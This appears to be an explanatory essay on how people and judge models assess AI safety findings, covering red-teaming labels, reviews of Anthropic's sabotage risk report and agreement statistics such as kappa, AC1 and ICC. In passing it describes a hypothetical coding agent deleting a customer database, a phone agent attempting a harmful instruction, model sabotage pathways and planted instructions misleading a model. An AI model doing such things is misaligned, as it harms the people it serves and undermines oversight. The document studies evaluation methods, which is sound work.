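# Reviewer disagreement and reliability in judging AI safety findings

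## Who judges AI safety findings, and what a review does

Reviewer reliability is the degree to which people who judge the same material reach the same answer, or one person reaches the same answer twice. Medical researchers have measured it for decades because their evidence summaries depend on readers who go through thousands of studies and decide which ones to include. AI safety depends on similar judgments. Developers and outside researchers test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, publish claims about the results and record what goes wrong in use. In each of these activities, a person decides what the evidence means or leaves the decision to a judge model, a language model that labels another model's output.

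### Where a person decides

In red teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a person or a judge model counts as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and also ran eight harmfulness evaluators on the same outputs. Changing the evaluator or the cutoff could change the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust.

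The cases that are hard to judge are often mundane. Suppose an agent that operates a phone receives a harmful instruction, tries to carry it out and taps the wrong icon. It did no damage, but it did not refuse either. The labelling exercise for *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used a third label, separate from "safe" and "unsafe", for failed actions of this kind, unless the action itself was unsafe. A study with only two labels would have to count the same output as either safe or unsafe, and that choice would change its safety figure.

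Claims in developers' documents need a different sort of judgement, about whether the evidence supports them. A model card (or system card) is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and safety findings. A risk report is a written argument about how much risk the developer's models pose. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. Part of its evidence was that fairly simple tricks, such as planting instructions in the text a model reads, could still mislead the model. METR, a non-profit that assessed the report from outside, thought this evidence barely bore on reliability but accepted the claim on other grounds (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

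An incident record describes something an AI system did in actual use. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer database, and engineers restore it from a backup four hours later. Whoever logs this could rate it as serious because of what the agent did, or as close to nothing because of how little the customers lost. Another person might blame the engineer who gave the agent permission to delete things, and doubt that the event belongs in a log of AI incidents. These choices affect risk reports, since a developer may argue that it has found no concerning incidents. METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents if it wanted that argument to be convincing.

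### The four steps of a systematic review

Medicine has the most explicit procedure for reviewing research findings. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines a systematic review as one that uses explicit, systematic methods to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question, and it provides a 27-item checklist of what such a review should report. Training slides from Cochrane, which produces reviews of health research, divide the process into ten steps. Cochrane's *Selecting studies* (2022) warns that choosing which studies to include "involves judgement" and strongly influences the outcome.

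Reviewers first screen the records from a literature search against criteria they wrote beforehand, usually by title and abstract and then by full text. In *The Value of a Second Reviewer for Study Selection in Systematic Reviews* (Stoll, Izadi and colleagues, 2019), two experienced reviewers separately read 15,000 titles and abstracts, looking for trials of behavioural treatments for chronic illness. At least one of them marked 810 as possibly eligible. After comparing their lists and discussing disagreements, they both read the full texts of 507 and kept 242.

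Next, reviewers extract data from each study. They record who took part, what treatment the participants received and what happened to them, and they note any assumptions they made where the study was unclear. Reviewers then appraise each study by asking whether flaws in its design or conduct could have skewed its result, which medical reviewers call assessing the risk of bias.

The fourth part, adjudication, is settling disagreements that arise in the other three. Reviewers may talk until they agree, call in a third person or apply a fixed rule. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether a study is eligible, and to define in advance how they will resolve disagreements. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* uses "independently" to mean that the reviewers were unaware of each other's decisions. In independent dual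 review, two people work this way and then compare their decisions. Single review, in which one person decides and nobody repeats the decision, takes less work but carries a higher risk of missing relevant studies.

### The counterparts in safety work

Some safety research follows these steps closely. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) assessed three developers' model reports against STREAM, a standard of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability. They chose the reports by stated conditions, such as a public commitment by the developer to test for these risks. For most of the tests, two analysts separately noted the passages, tables and figures relevant to each criterion and judged whether the report satisfied it fully, partially or not at all. All three authors then went through every judgement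 together, settling most disputes by consensus and a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for objections. They felt that some subjective judgement was unavoidable even with a detailed rubric.

Most safety judgements fit the medical pattern less well. The counterpart of screening is deciding which outputs count as harmful or which events count as incidents, and reviewers often do this without a fixed question. *What Counts as Attack Success?* found that red-teaming researchers often take their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating them. In the case of Anthropic's pilot report, the question changed during the work. The report is organised around nine pathways by which a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and Bowman (2025), who co-wrote the report, recalled in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*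 that the team had to keep refining the list. That is reasonable in a first attempt, but a second team starting from scratch might have drawn up different pathways, and a difference between the two verdicts would then be hard to interpret.

Extraction corresponds to reading test results and test conditions from a model card, which is difficult when the card omits details. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports fully described how the developers had elicited the models' best performance, meaning the prompts, tools and computing effort behind a score. Medical reviewers also find gaps, but they can write to a study's investigators, while a safety reviewer's access depends on what the developer agrees to share. METR had more information than readers of the public version, because it saw unredacted drafts and could put questions to Anthropic, but it still could not directly verify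 the company's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models.

For appraisal, the equivalent task is deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, but there is no reference answer. Stoll and colleagues could count a study as wrongly excluded when one reviewer had rejected it and the pair later included it, because the pair's final consensus served as the answer key. There is no such key for the statement that a model's sabotage risk is "very low", and Anthropic itself wrote that it could not reach a consensus on a precise probability. A reporting checklist cannot provide a reference answer either. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a model report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, provided it contains enough information for outsiders to notice the flaws.

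Adjudication carries over easily to labelling tasks. For *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models, two native speakers per language labelled a sample of 250 outputs and a third rater settled their disagreements. In the phone-agent study, a third expert also joined after two had labelled separately. Nobody had the job of settling the remaining disputes over the pilot risk report. In the post announcing it, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did not endorse every concern the reviewers had raised. They thought more time would have resolved some disagreements, but preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. Readers therefore have both the argument and the objections, and must weigh them for themselves.

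### How many people review a finding

The pilot risk report is one of the better documented cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues list four authors for the main report and two people, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, for the internal review. This listing doesn't show whether both reviewers assessed every claim or divided the work. The outside reviewer was METR, which says that "a small team" worked on the review and later shared the material with the rest of its core staff. METR doesn't name the team's members or say how many there were. The "hundreds of people" Bowman mentioned in his talk were people the team had to talk to while gathering information, for example about who would notice a model misbehaving, rather than reviewers.

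Bowman called METR independent because it is a non-profit with no financial relationship to Anthropic. The two reviews were not independent in the PRISMA sense, however, because METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. Both reviewers agreed that the risk was low. Their agreement is useful, but it is weaker evidence than the same verdict from two teams that had not seen each other's work.

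The practice continued in 2026. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the redacted text had gone to its internal Stress-Testing Team and would go to some external reviewers, but it did not say how many people were involved. METR (2026) also reviewed that report, again with access to a draft of the internal review. Where a developer gives no number, the right entry is "not disclosed", because the omission does not mean that only one person reviewed the report.

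Red-team studies vary in who judges their findings and how many people do so. The human labels in *What Counts as Attack Success?* came from one annotator, its first author, which the paper lists as a limitation. Eight of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used some form of human evaluation. One hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and others relied on students or collaborators. The interviews revealed no common standard for choosing evaluators. Even Reed and colleagues had only one analyst make the first assessment of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report, because they were short of time, before all three discussed it.

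STREAM would make it routine to report such details for human-graded chemical and biological tests. To earn full credit, a developer must state how many graders it used, how many judged each item independently, how much they agreed and how it settled their disagreements.

### Reliability, validity and shared error

Reliability is how much repeated judgements of the same item agree. Validity is how closely a judgement matches the truth it is meant to capture. Three more terms describe a reviewer's errors when the truth is known. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 model replies, of which 50 are truly harmful.

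| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 40 | 95 |
| Reviewer does not flag it | 10 | 855 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the reviewer flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the reviewer does not flag, 855 out of 950, or 90%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Medical screening uses the same terms, with "relevant" in place of "harmful".

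The reviewer in the table looks competent but would report a harmful rate of 13.5%, because 135 replies carry a flag. That is nearly three times the true rate. In general:

reported rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If half of the 1,000 replies were harmful, the same reviewer would flag 400 of the 500 harmful ones and 50 of the 500 harmless ones, and so would report 45% as harmful instead of 50%. A reviewer whose error rates stay the same can therefore overstate the harm from a model that rarely gives harmful replies and understate it for one that often does. Attack success rates are calculated from such labels, so they can be wrong in the same way.

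Safety reviewers can rarely fill in such a table, because nobody knows the correct answers for its true column. They can measure agreement instead, often with kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two reviewers would reach by chance. How much reassurance agreement offers depends on whether the reviewers' errors are random or systematic. Cochrane's handbook draws this distinction for studies, calling random error imprecision and systematic error bias. Repeating a biased study many times would still give the wrong answer on average.

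Suppose a second reviewer joins the first, also with a sensitivity of 80%. If their misses are random and independent, each will miss about 10 of the 50 harmful replies, but both will miss only about 2. They will disagree on about 16 others, which adjudication can correct. Now suppose all their misses occur because the same guide taught them that a request framed as fiction is harmless. They will miss the same 10 replies and agree on all 50, and a third reviewer trained on that guide would miss those 10 too. Stoll and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own study, which would have undercounted mistakes if both reviewers had wrongly excluded the same paper.

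McCaslin and colleagues write that high agreement between graders supports a test's validity. It does, unless the graders share a blind spot, which is a good reason for their standard, STREAM, to also cover graders' qualifications, affiliations and recruitment. In a mild example of this risk, all three people who judged the model reports for Reed and colleagues had helped to write STREAM. This probably made their readings more consistent, but if they shared an odd interpretation, comparing notes would not have revealed it. The companies' safety teams, who saw the judgements before publication, were the most likely to catch it.

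## How agreement between reviewers is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of jointly reviewed items on which two reviewers gave the same answer. But when harmful outputs are rare, two reviewers who mark almost everything harmless without reading it will agree nearly every time. Most agreement statistics therefore subtract an estimate of the agreement expected by chance, and much of the argument between statisticians is about how to make that estimate.

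### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to replace an earlier coefficient, Scott's pi, according to *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022). To see how kappa works, suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts of conversations with a model, and each flags those with harmful output.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
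|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers both flagged 20 of the 1,000 transcripts and both passed over 940, so their observed agreement is 96%. Each flagged 40 transcripts, or 4%. If they had kept those rates but picked transcripts independently at random, both would have flagged 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the transcripts and both would have passed over 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%. Chance agreement is the sum, 92.32%.

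kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.0368 / 0.0768 = 0.48

The denominator is the most the reviewers could have improved on chance agreement, here 7.68 percentage points, and they improved on it by 3.68 points. Kappa is 1 if they agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if their decisions were unrelated, and calculating it does not imply that anybody guessed.

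### Why kappa falls when harmful items are rare

In a different batch of 1,000 transcripts, both reviewers flag 480, each alone flags another 20, and neither flags the remaining 480. Observed agreement is again 96%, with 40 disputes. But each reviewer now flags half of the transcripts, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.46 / 0.50 = 0.92.

This is the prevalence effect, which many writers call the kappa paradox. It doesn't require any change in the reviewers' skill, as Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, showed algebraically. Assume that both reviewers have the same sensitivity and specificity, call it s, and that their errors are independent. If P is the prevalence of harmful transcripts, then:

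kappa = (2s − 1)² P(1 − P) / [(2s − 1)² P(1 − P) + s(1 − s)]

If s = 0.98, the reviewers agree on 96% of transcripts at any prevalence, but kappa is 0.92 when half of the transcripts are harmful and 0.48 when 2% are. The resulting transcript counts almost exactly match those in the two batches above, so the same pair of reviewers could have produced both results.

The lower figure reflects a real problem. With 20 harmful transcripts in 1,000, each reviewer correctly flags about 20 and also wrongly flags about 20 of the 980 harmless ones, so half of their flags are false alarms. With 500 harmful transcripts, 98% of their flags are right. The reviewers are equally careful in both batches, but anyone acting on a single flag should trust it much less in the first batch.

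Positive agreement shows this more directly. It is the share of one reviewer's flags that the other reviewer confirms, averaged over the two:

positive agreement = 2 × (both flag) / (flags by A + flags by B)

Positive agreement for the first batch is 40 / 80, or 50%. Negative agreement, the same calculation for unflagged transcripts, is 1,880 / 1,920, or 98%. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) recommends reporting both figures, because a doctor usually wants to know how likely a colleague is to give the same answer, and kappa doesn't measure that.

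Gwet proposed a different solution, a coefficient named AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, where π is the average of the two flagging rates:

chance agreement in AC1 = 2π(1 − π)

In the first batch, π is 0.04, so the chance term is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.0768) / (1 − 0.0768) ≈ 0.96.

| | 4% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
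| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 96% |
| Negative agreement | 98% | 96% |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Kappa ranks the second batch far above the first, and AC1 ranks it slightly below.

### Experts judging peer reviews

A large recent dataset shows the same divergence. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the reviews, and three AI models wrote the others. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 single criticisms. For each criticism, a scientist from the paper's field judged first whether it was correct, then how significant it was, and then whether the evidence for it was sufficient. A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms, covering 27 papers. The pairs of scientists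 agreed on correctness as follows.

| Criticisms written by | Number | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewers | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The first row implies that the scientists called about 90% of the human-written criticisms correct. Two people who did that at random would agree about 83% of the time, which leaves little agreement beyond chance for kappa to measure. The same arithmetic implies that both scientists rejected about 11 of the 568 criticisms and disagreed on about 87. When one scientist called a human-written criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about one time in five, compared with a little over half the time for AI-written criticisms. AC1 barely reflects this considerable difference.

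The study's instructions may explain some of the disputes. Scientists were told to choose "not correct" if they had even slight doubt, and people differ in how easily they doubt. The scientists had no training or calibration session beforehand.

The choice of statistic also changes which question appears to have the least agreement. Across all the criticisms that two scientists judged, AC1 was 0.82 for correctness, 0.86 for evidence and 0.44 for significance, and Kim and colleagues concluded that significance was the most subjective of the three. Kappa, however, was highest for significance, at 0.31, compared with 0.28 for correctness and 0.12 for evidence. Neither ranking compares the questions on equal terms, because significance had three possible answers and the others had two.

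These disagreements matter less for the study's averages than for its individual labels. The scientists rated 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer as correct, against 86.2% for GPT-5.2, the most accurate AI reviewer. That gap is smaller than the 14% of criticisms on which paired scientists disagreed, but each scientist judged all the reviews of a given paper, so a strict scientist was strict with both humans and models. Random errors also tend to cancel over hundreds of criticisms. A single verdict that a human reviewer's criticism is wrong could still result from one scientist's strictness or a random error.

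### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Gwet's case for AC1 begins with two raters who sort 125 people into "+" and "−". They agree that 118 belong in "+" and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance. Gwet thought this result was plainly wrong and proposed counting agreement as chance only when at least one rater was unsure and picked a category at random. Nobody can observe which ratings were guesses, so AC1 estimates their share from how evenly the ratings divide between the categories. When nearly all ratings fall in one category, the estimated share is low.

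Supporters of AC1 value its stability. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) analysed pairs of clinicians who interviewed the same patients for personality disorders. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1 across the diagnoses, while AC1 stayed between 0.75 and 1, close to the percentage agreement. The paper, which Gwet co-authored, recommended AC1 for this reason. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) also favoured AC1, after three evaluators rated the quality of 57 randomised trials.

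Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the chance term in AC1 is not a rate of agreement. The term is 2π(1 − π), which is how often two raters disagree if each independently flags a share π of items. In the transcript example it was 7.68%, or 100% minus kappa's chance term of 92.32%. Because AC1 uses this term, it rises as one category becomes dominant, even though that is when agreement is easiest to reach.

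AC1 can be oddly high even when reviewers flag transcripts at random. Two reviewers who each flag a random 4% of transcripts would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.92, the same AC1 as the careful pair who flagged half of the second batch. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each rate 90% of items positive and never rate the same item negative, which is the most they can disagree at those rates. Their AC1 is still 0.76, while their kappa is −0.11.

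Their objection seems decisive against using AC1 as a replacement for kappa, though they leave open whether it could have a separate role with its own scale of interpretation. The objection also bears on Gwet's example, where the two raters agreed on 94.4% of people but gave no sign of being able to agree on who was a "−". Whether that matters depends on what the raters were looking for. Red-team reviewers usually look for the rare category, as do people who screen literature or search incident logs for severe events. For them, a high AC1 can mean little more than that most items were easy to dismiss.

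Many researchers now report several coefficients. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports kappa, AC1 and PABAK. PABAK is an adjusted kappa equal to twice the observed agreement minus one, so it is 0.92 for both batches of transcripts. *ragR* (2026), which presents software for testing AI systems that look up documents before answering, treats kappa and AC1 as complementary. Reporting the table's four counts is better still, because readers can then calculate any of these figures, including positive agreement.

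### Ordered scales

Kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That makes sense for "harmful" and "harmless", but on a severity scale from 1 to 4, a dispute between 3 and 4 is milder than one between 1 and 4. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The usual choices for the weights, on a scale with K levels, are:

linear weight = 1 − (levels apart) / (K − 1)

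quadratic weight = 1 − [(levels apart) / (K − 1)]²

With four levels, ratings one level apart get a credit of 0.67 under linear weights and 0.89 under quadratic weights. Weighted kappa uses the ordinary kappa formula, with the average credit over all items as the observed agreement and the average credit expected from unrelated decisions as the chance agreement.

A classic dataset shows how much the weights matter. Landis and Koch (1977, *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*) reanalysed diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who had sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for only 64 patients, or 43%. Kappa calculated from the published table is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. All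 three values are legitimate, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researchers name the weights, preferably ones they chose before seeing the data.

Weighting can also make a consistent difference in strictness between reviewers harder to notice. The Winnipeg neurologist put 84 of the 149 patients in the "certain" class, and the New Orleans neurologist put 44 there. Much of their disagreement was between neighbouring classes, which quadratic weights give nearly full credit, but the Winnipeg neurologist's count of certain cases is still almost double the other's. Comparing how often each reviewer uses each level reveals this difference, which a single coefficient cannot show.

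AC1 also has a weighted version, AC2. *PrivDev* (2026), a study of labels for types of personal data, relies on AC2 with quadratic weights to judge whether its raters were reliable enough. The objection to AC1's chance term applies to AC2 in much the same way.

### More than two reviewers

In 1971, the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a measure of agreement for three or more reviewers, known as Fleiss's kappa. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, which pools all reviewers' flagging rates, rather than Cohen's kappa, which keeps them separate. Each item's score is the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If two of three reviewers flag a transcript, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the transcript scores one third.

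Suppose three reviewers read 100 transcripts. All three flag 6 transcripts, two flag another 4, one flags another 4, and nobody flags the other 86. The 92 unanimous transcripts score 1 each and the 8 split ones score a third each, so average agreement is 94.7%. The reviewers issued 30 flags in 300 judgements, a rate of 10%, so chance agreement is 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%. Fleiss's kappa is (0.947 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.70.

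Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With Krippendorff's alpha, researchers can define disagreement to suit the scale, for instance by counting larger gaps more heavily, and they can include items that some reviewers skipped. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), four graders from a larger group marked each assignment. The researchers had planned to use Fleiss's kappa, but switched to alpha and AC2 after realising that kappa requires a complete set of grades and ignores the order of the marks.

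Alpha doesn't escape the prevalence effect. For the first batch of transcripts it comes to 0.48, like kappa.

### Numerical scores and the gain from more raters

When reviewers give numerical scores, such as a risk rating from 0 to 10, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items themselves and not from the raters or from error. Suppose that true differences between items contribute a variance of 4 and rater error contributes a variance of 6. For one rater:

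ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance) = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40

If k raters score every item and the researchers use the average, independent errors partly cancel, and the error variance shrinks to 6 / k. With three raters the ICC of the average is 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result without needing the variances. If R is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

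reliability of average = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

| Number of raters | One rater's ICC is 0.40 | One rater's ICC is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Adding a second rater increases reliability the most, and each later rater adds less. If a single rater's ICC is 0.40, it takes six raters to reach 0.80 and fourteen to reach 0.90. If better instructions could raise a single rater's ICC from 0.40 to 0.70, they would improve reliability about as much as adding two or three raters.

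The single-rater and average figures are easy to mix up, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports. Suppose five people score a sample of reports in a trial run, and one reviewer will score the rest. If the ICC for the five people's average score is 0.77, the ICC for the lone reviewer is 0.40. *Convergence of patient- and physician-reported outcomes in the French National Registry*, a study of muscular dystrophy patients, used the single-rater version because its researchers planned to rely on one person's measurement.

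Another choice is between consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose one reviewer scores three reports 2, 4 and 6 and another scores them 4, 6 and 8. They rank the reports identically but always differ by two points, so the ICC is 1 for consistency and 0.67 for absolute agreement. Consistency is enough if the scores only serve to rank reports. If a score of 5 or more triggers some action, the constant gap matters because the reviewers would disagree about whether the middle report reaches that threshold.

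### The Landis and Koch labels

Most papers interpret kappa using labels from Landis and Koch: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. A kappa of 0.48 is therefore "moderate". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of the methods in such studies, found that most of them interpret kappa this way.

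Landis and Koch called the cut-offs "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, the multiple sclerosis diagnoses. The cut-offs do not come from any study of what level of agreement is good enough. Even in that example, the label depends on the weights. Different weights give values of 0.21 and 0.38, which count as fair, and 0.52, which counts as moderate.

Other scales use different cutoffs. Wongpakaran and colleagues list scales by the statistician Douglas Altman and by Fleiss. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians read blood-flow tests, applied both the usual scale and a stricter one by Mary McHugh.

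| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Fair | Fair | Poor | Minimal |
| 0.48 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good | Weak |
| 0.78 | Substantial | Good | Excellent | Moderate |

The prevalence effect is a more serious problem, and changing the cutoffs between labels would not fix it. Agreement between the two reviewers with 98% sensitivity and specificity is rated "moderate" on one batch of transcripts and "almost perfect" on the other. The label depends on both the reviewers and the transcripts, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a new set of transcripts with a different prevalence.

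Some researchers also apply these labels to AC1, which is harder to defend. Kim and colleagues did so, and labelled the scientists' agreement on human-written criticisms "slight" under kappa and "almost perfect" under AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should do this, because AC1 is usually larger than kappa, often by a wide margin. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, an overview for radiologists, gives the same advice.

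### How little ten items can show

An agreement statistic from a sample is an estimate, and a small sample makes it a very loose one. Suppose two reviewers judge ten outputs. Both flag four, neither flags four, and they split over two. Agreement is 80%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. An approximate standard error is:

standard error = √[observed × (1 − observed) / n] / (1 − chance)

For ten outputs this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) / 0.5 = 0.25. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.10 to 1.10. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so the upper end is a sign that the approximation is inaccurate here. An exact interval for eight agreements out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, which gives a kappa between −0.11 and 0.95 if chance agreement stays at 50%. The ten outputs are therefore compatible with both worse-than-chance agreement and almost perfect agreement. With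 100 outputs and the same proportions, the approximate interval narrows to between 0.44 and 0.76.

Kappa is just as erratic in real samples of this size. In the study by Wongpakaran and colleagues, one pair of clinicians assessed ten patients. For paranoid personality disorder, they agreed that nine patients did not have it and disagreed about the tenth, so agreement was 90% and kappa was 0. For borderline personality disorder, they also disagreed about one patient, but they agreed that one of the others had the disorder, and that one patient raised kappa to 0.62 while agreement was still 90%.

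Rare categories make agreement even harder to measure. In the first batch of 1,000 transcripts, only 60 were flagged by either reviewer. A random sample of ten has a 54% chance of including none of those 60. Both reviewers would then have marked every sampled transcript harmless, and kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero. AC1 would be exactly 1, even though the sample would contain no evidence about whether the reviewers can recognise harm. Even for the full batch, the interval around the kappa of 0.48 is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.62, because nearly all the useful information is in those 60 transcripts. For the balanced batch of the same size, the interval is 0.90 to 0.94.

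Published advice on sample size varies with the purpose. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found through simulations that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on how many levels the scale has. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans for infected joint replacements, calculated that it needed 59 cases to test against a kappa of 0.50. Even samples in this range can leave wide confidence intervals. In *Development, inter-rater reliability and feasibility of a checklist to assess implementation (Ch-IMP)*, two raters applied a checklist to 27 systematic reviews. They agreed 89% of the time on one item about leadership, and kappa for that item was 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.89.

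### Agreement without accuracy

All of these statistics measure reliability, not validity. *Understanding Interobserver Agreement* (Viera and Garrett, 2005) gives the example of two doctors who agree that a patient wheezes but need other evidence, such as a chest X-ray, to tell whether the wheezes indicate pneumonia.

The counts from the first batch of transcripts fit two reviewers who each catch 98% of the harmful transcripts, but they fit a much worse situation equally well. Suppose that 100 of the transcripts are harmful, and that 80 of those contain working attack code that neither reviewer knows how to recognise. Both reviewers flag the other 20, and all 40 disputed transcripts are harmless. Each reviewer then has a sensitivity of only 20%. Kappa is still 0.48, positive agreement 50% and AC1 0.96, because the 80 missed transcripts are among the 940 that neither reviewer flagged.

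Some agreement statistics don't account for errors that raters share. The model behind AC1 assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is always right, so it excludes the case of two confident raters with the same gap in their knowledge. The ICC has a similar weakness. If every rater scores well-written reports as safer than they are, the ICC treats that shared error as a real difference between reports. Adding raters makes the average score more reliable but doesn't reduce the shared error, and the Spearman–Brown formula doesn't show that the error remains.

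Shared errors are a particular worry when the reviewers are AI models. Kim and colleagues found that a pair of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for a pair from two human reviewers. The models also shared weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't have, such as a limited grasp of the conventions of particular subfields. If two such models agree, the second opinion may add less than a person's would.

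Measuring accuracy takes an answer key, even a small one. To find out which criticisms matched, Kim and colleagues used a judge model on 65,704 pairs, and they first tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled by hand. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With those two figures they could correct the judge's raw rate of matches, using a formula by the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen:

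true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the reviewer in the earlier example who reported 13.5% of replies as harmful, the correction gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 5%, which is the true rate. The correction relies on the hand labels, so if the people who wrote them shared the judge's mistakes, those mistakes would remain.

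## What a second reader finds that one reader misses

A systematic review's final list of studies can be used to check the decisions of the people who screened them, as in the study by Stoll and colleagues. Since the early 2000s, several groups have used such lists to measure how many studies a single reader misses and how many of those a second reader finds.

### How much single screening misses

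Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, ran a randomised trial with 280 volunteers from 60 countries. After a training exercise, the researchers assigned each volunteer 100 abstracts to judge as relevant or irrelevant by written criteria. The abstracts covered a drug topic for 159 volunteers and a public health topic for the other 121. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts, so about 12 people read each one. The researchers used two published systematic reviews as the answer key.

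One reviewer missed 13% of the relevant studies, and two reviewers together missed 3%. Specificity fell from 79.2% with one reviewer to 68.7% with two, so pairs sent many more irrelevant studies to full-text review.

Edwards, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews*, divided 22,571 records among four reviewers so that two people read every record and each reviewer worked with each of the others. Single reviewers missed 8% of the eligible trials on average, ranging from 0 to 24%. Adding a second reviewer increased the number of trials found by 9% on average and by 32% at most. Kappa was above 0.8 for two of the six pairs, above 0.6 for three and above 0.4 for the last. Disagreements were also worth following up, since 22% of the reports flagged by only one reviewer were eligible, compared with 81% of those flagged by both.

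Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, combined these results with three later evaluations, for a total of 23 single screenings by nine reviewers. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience.

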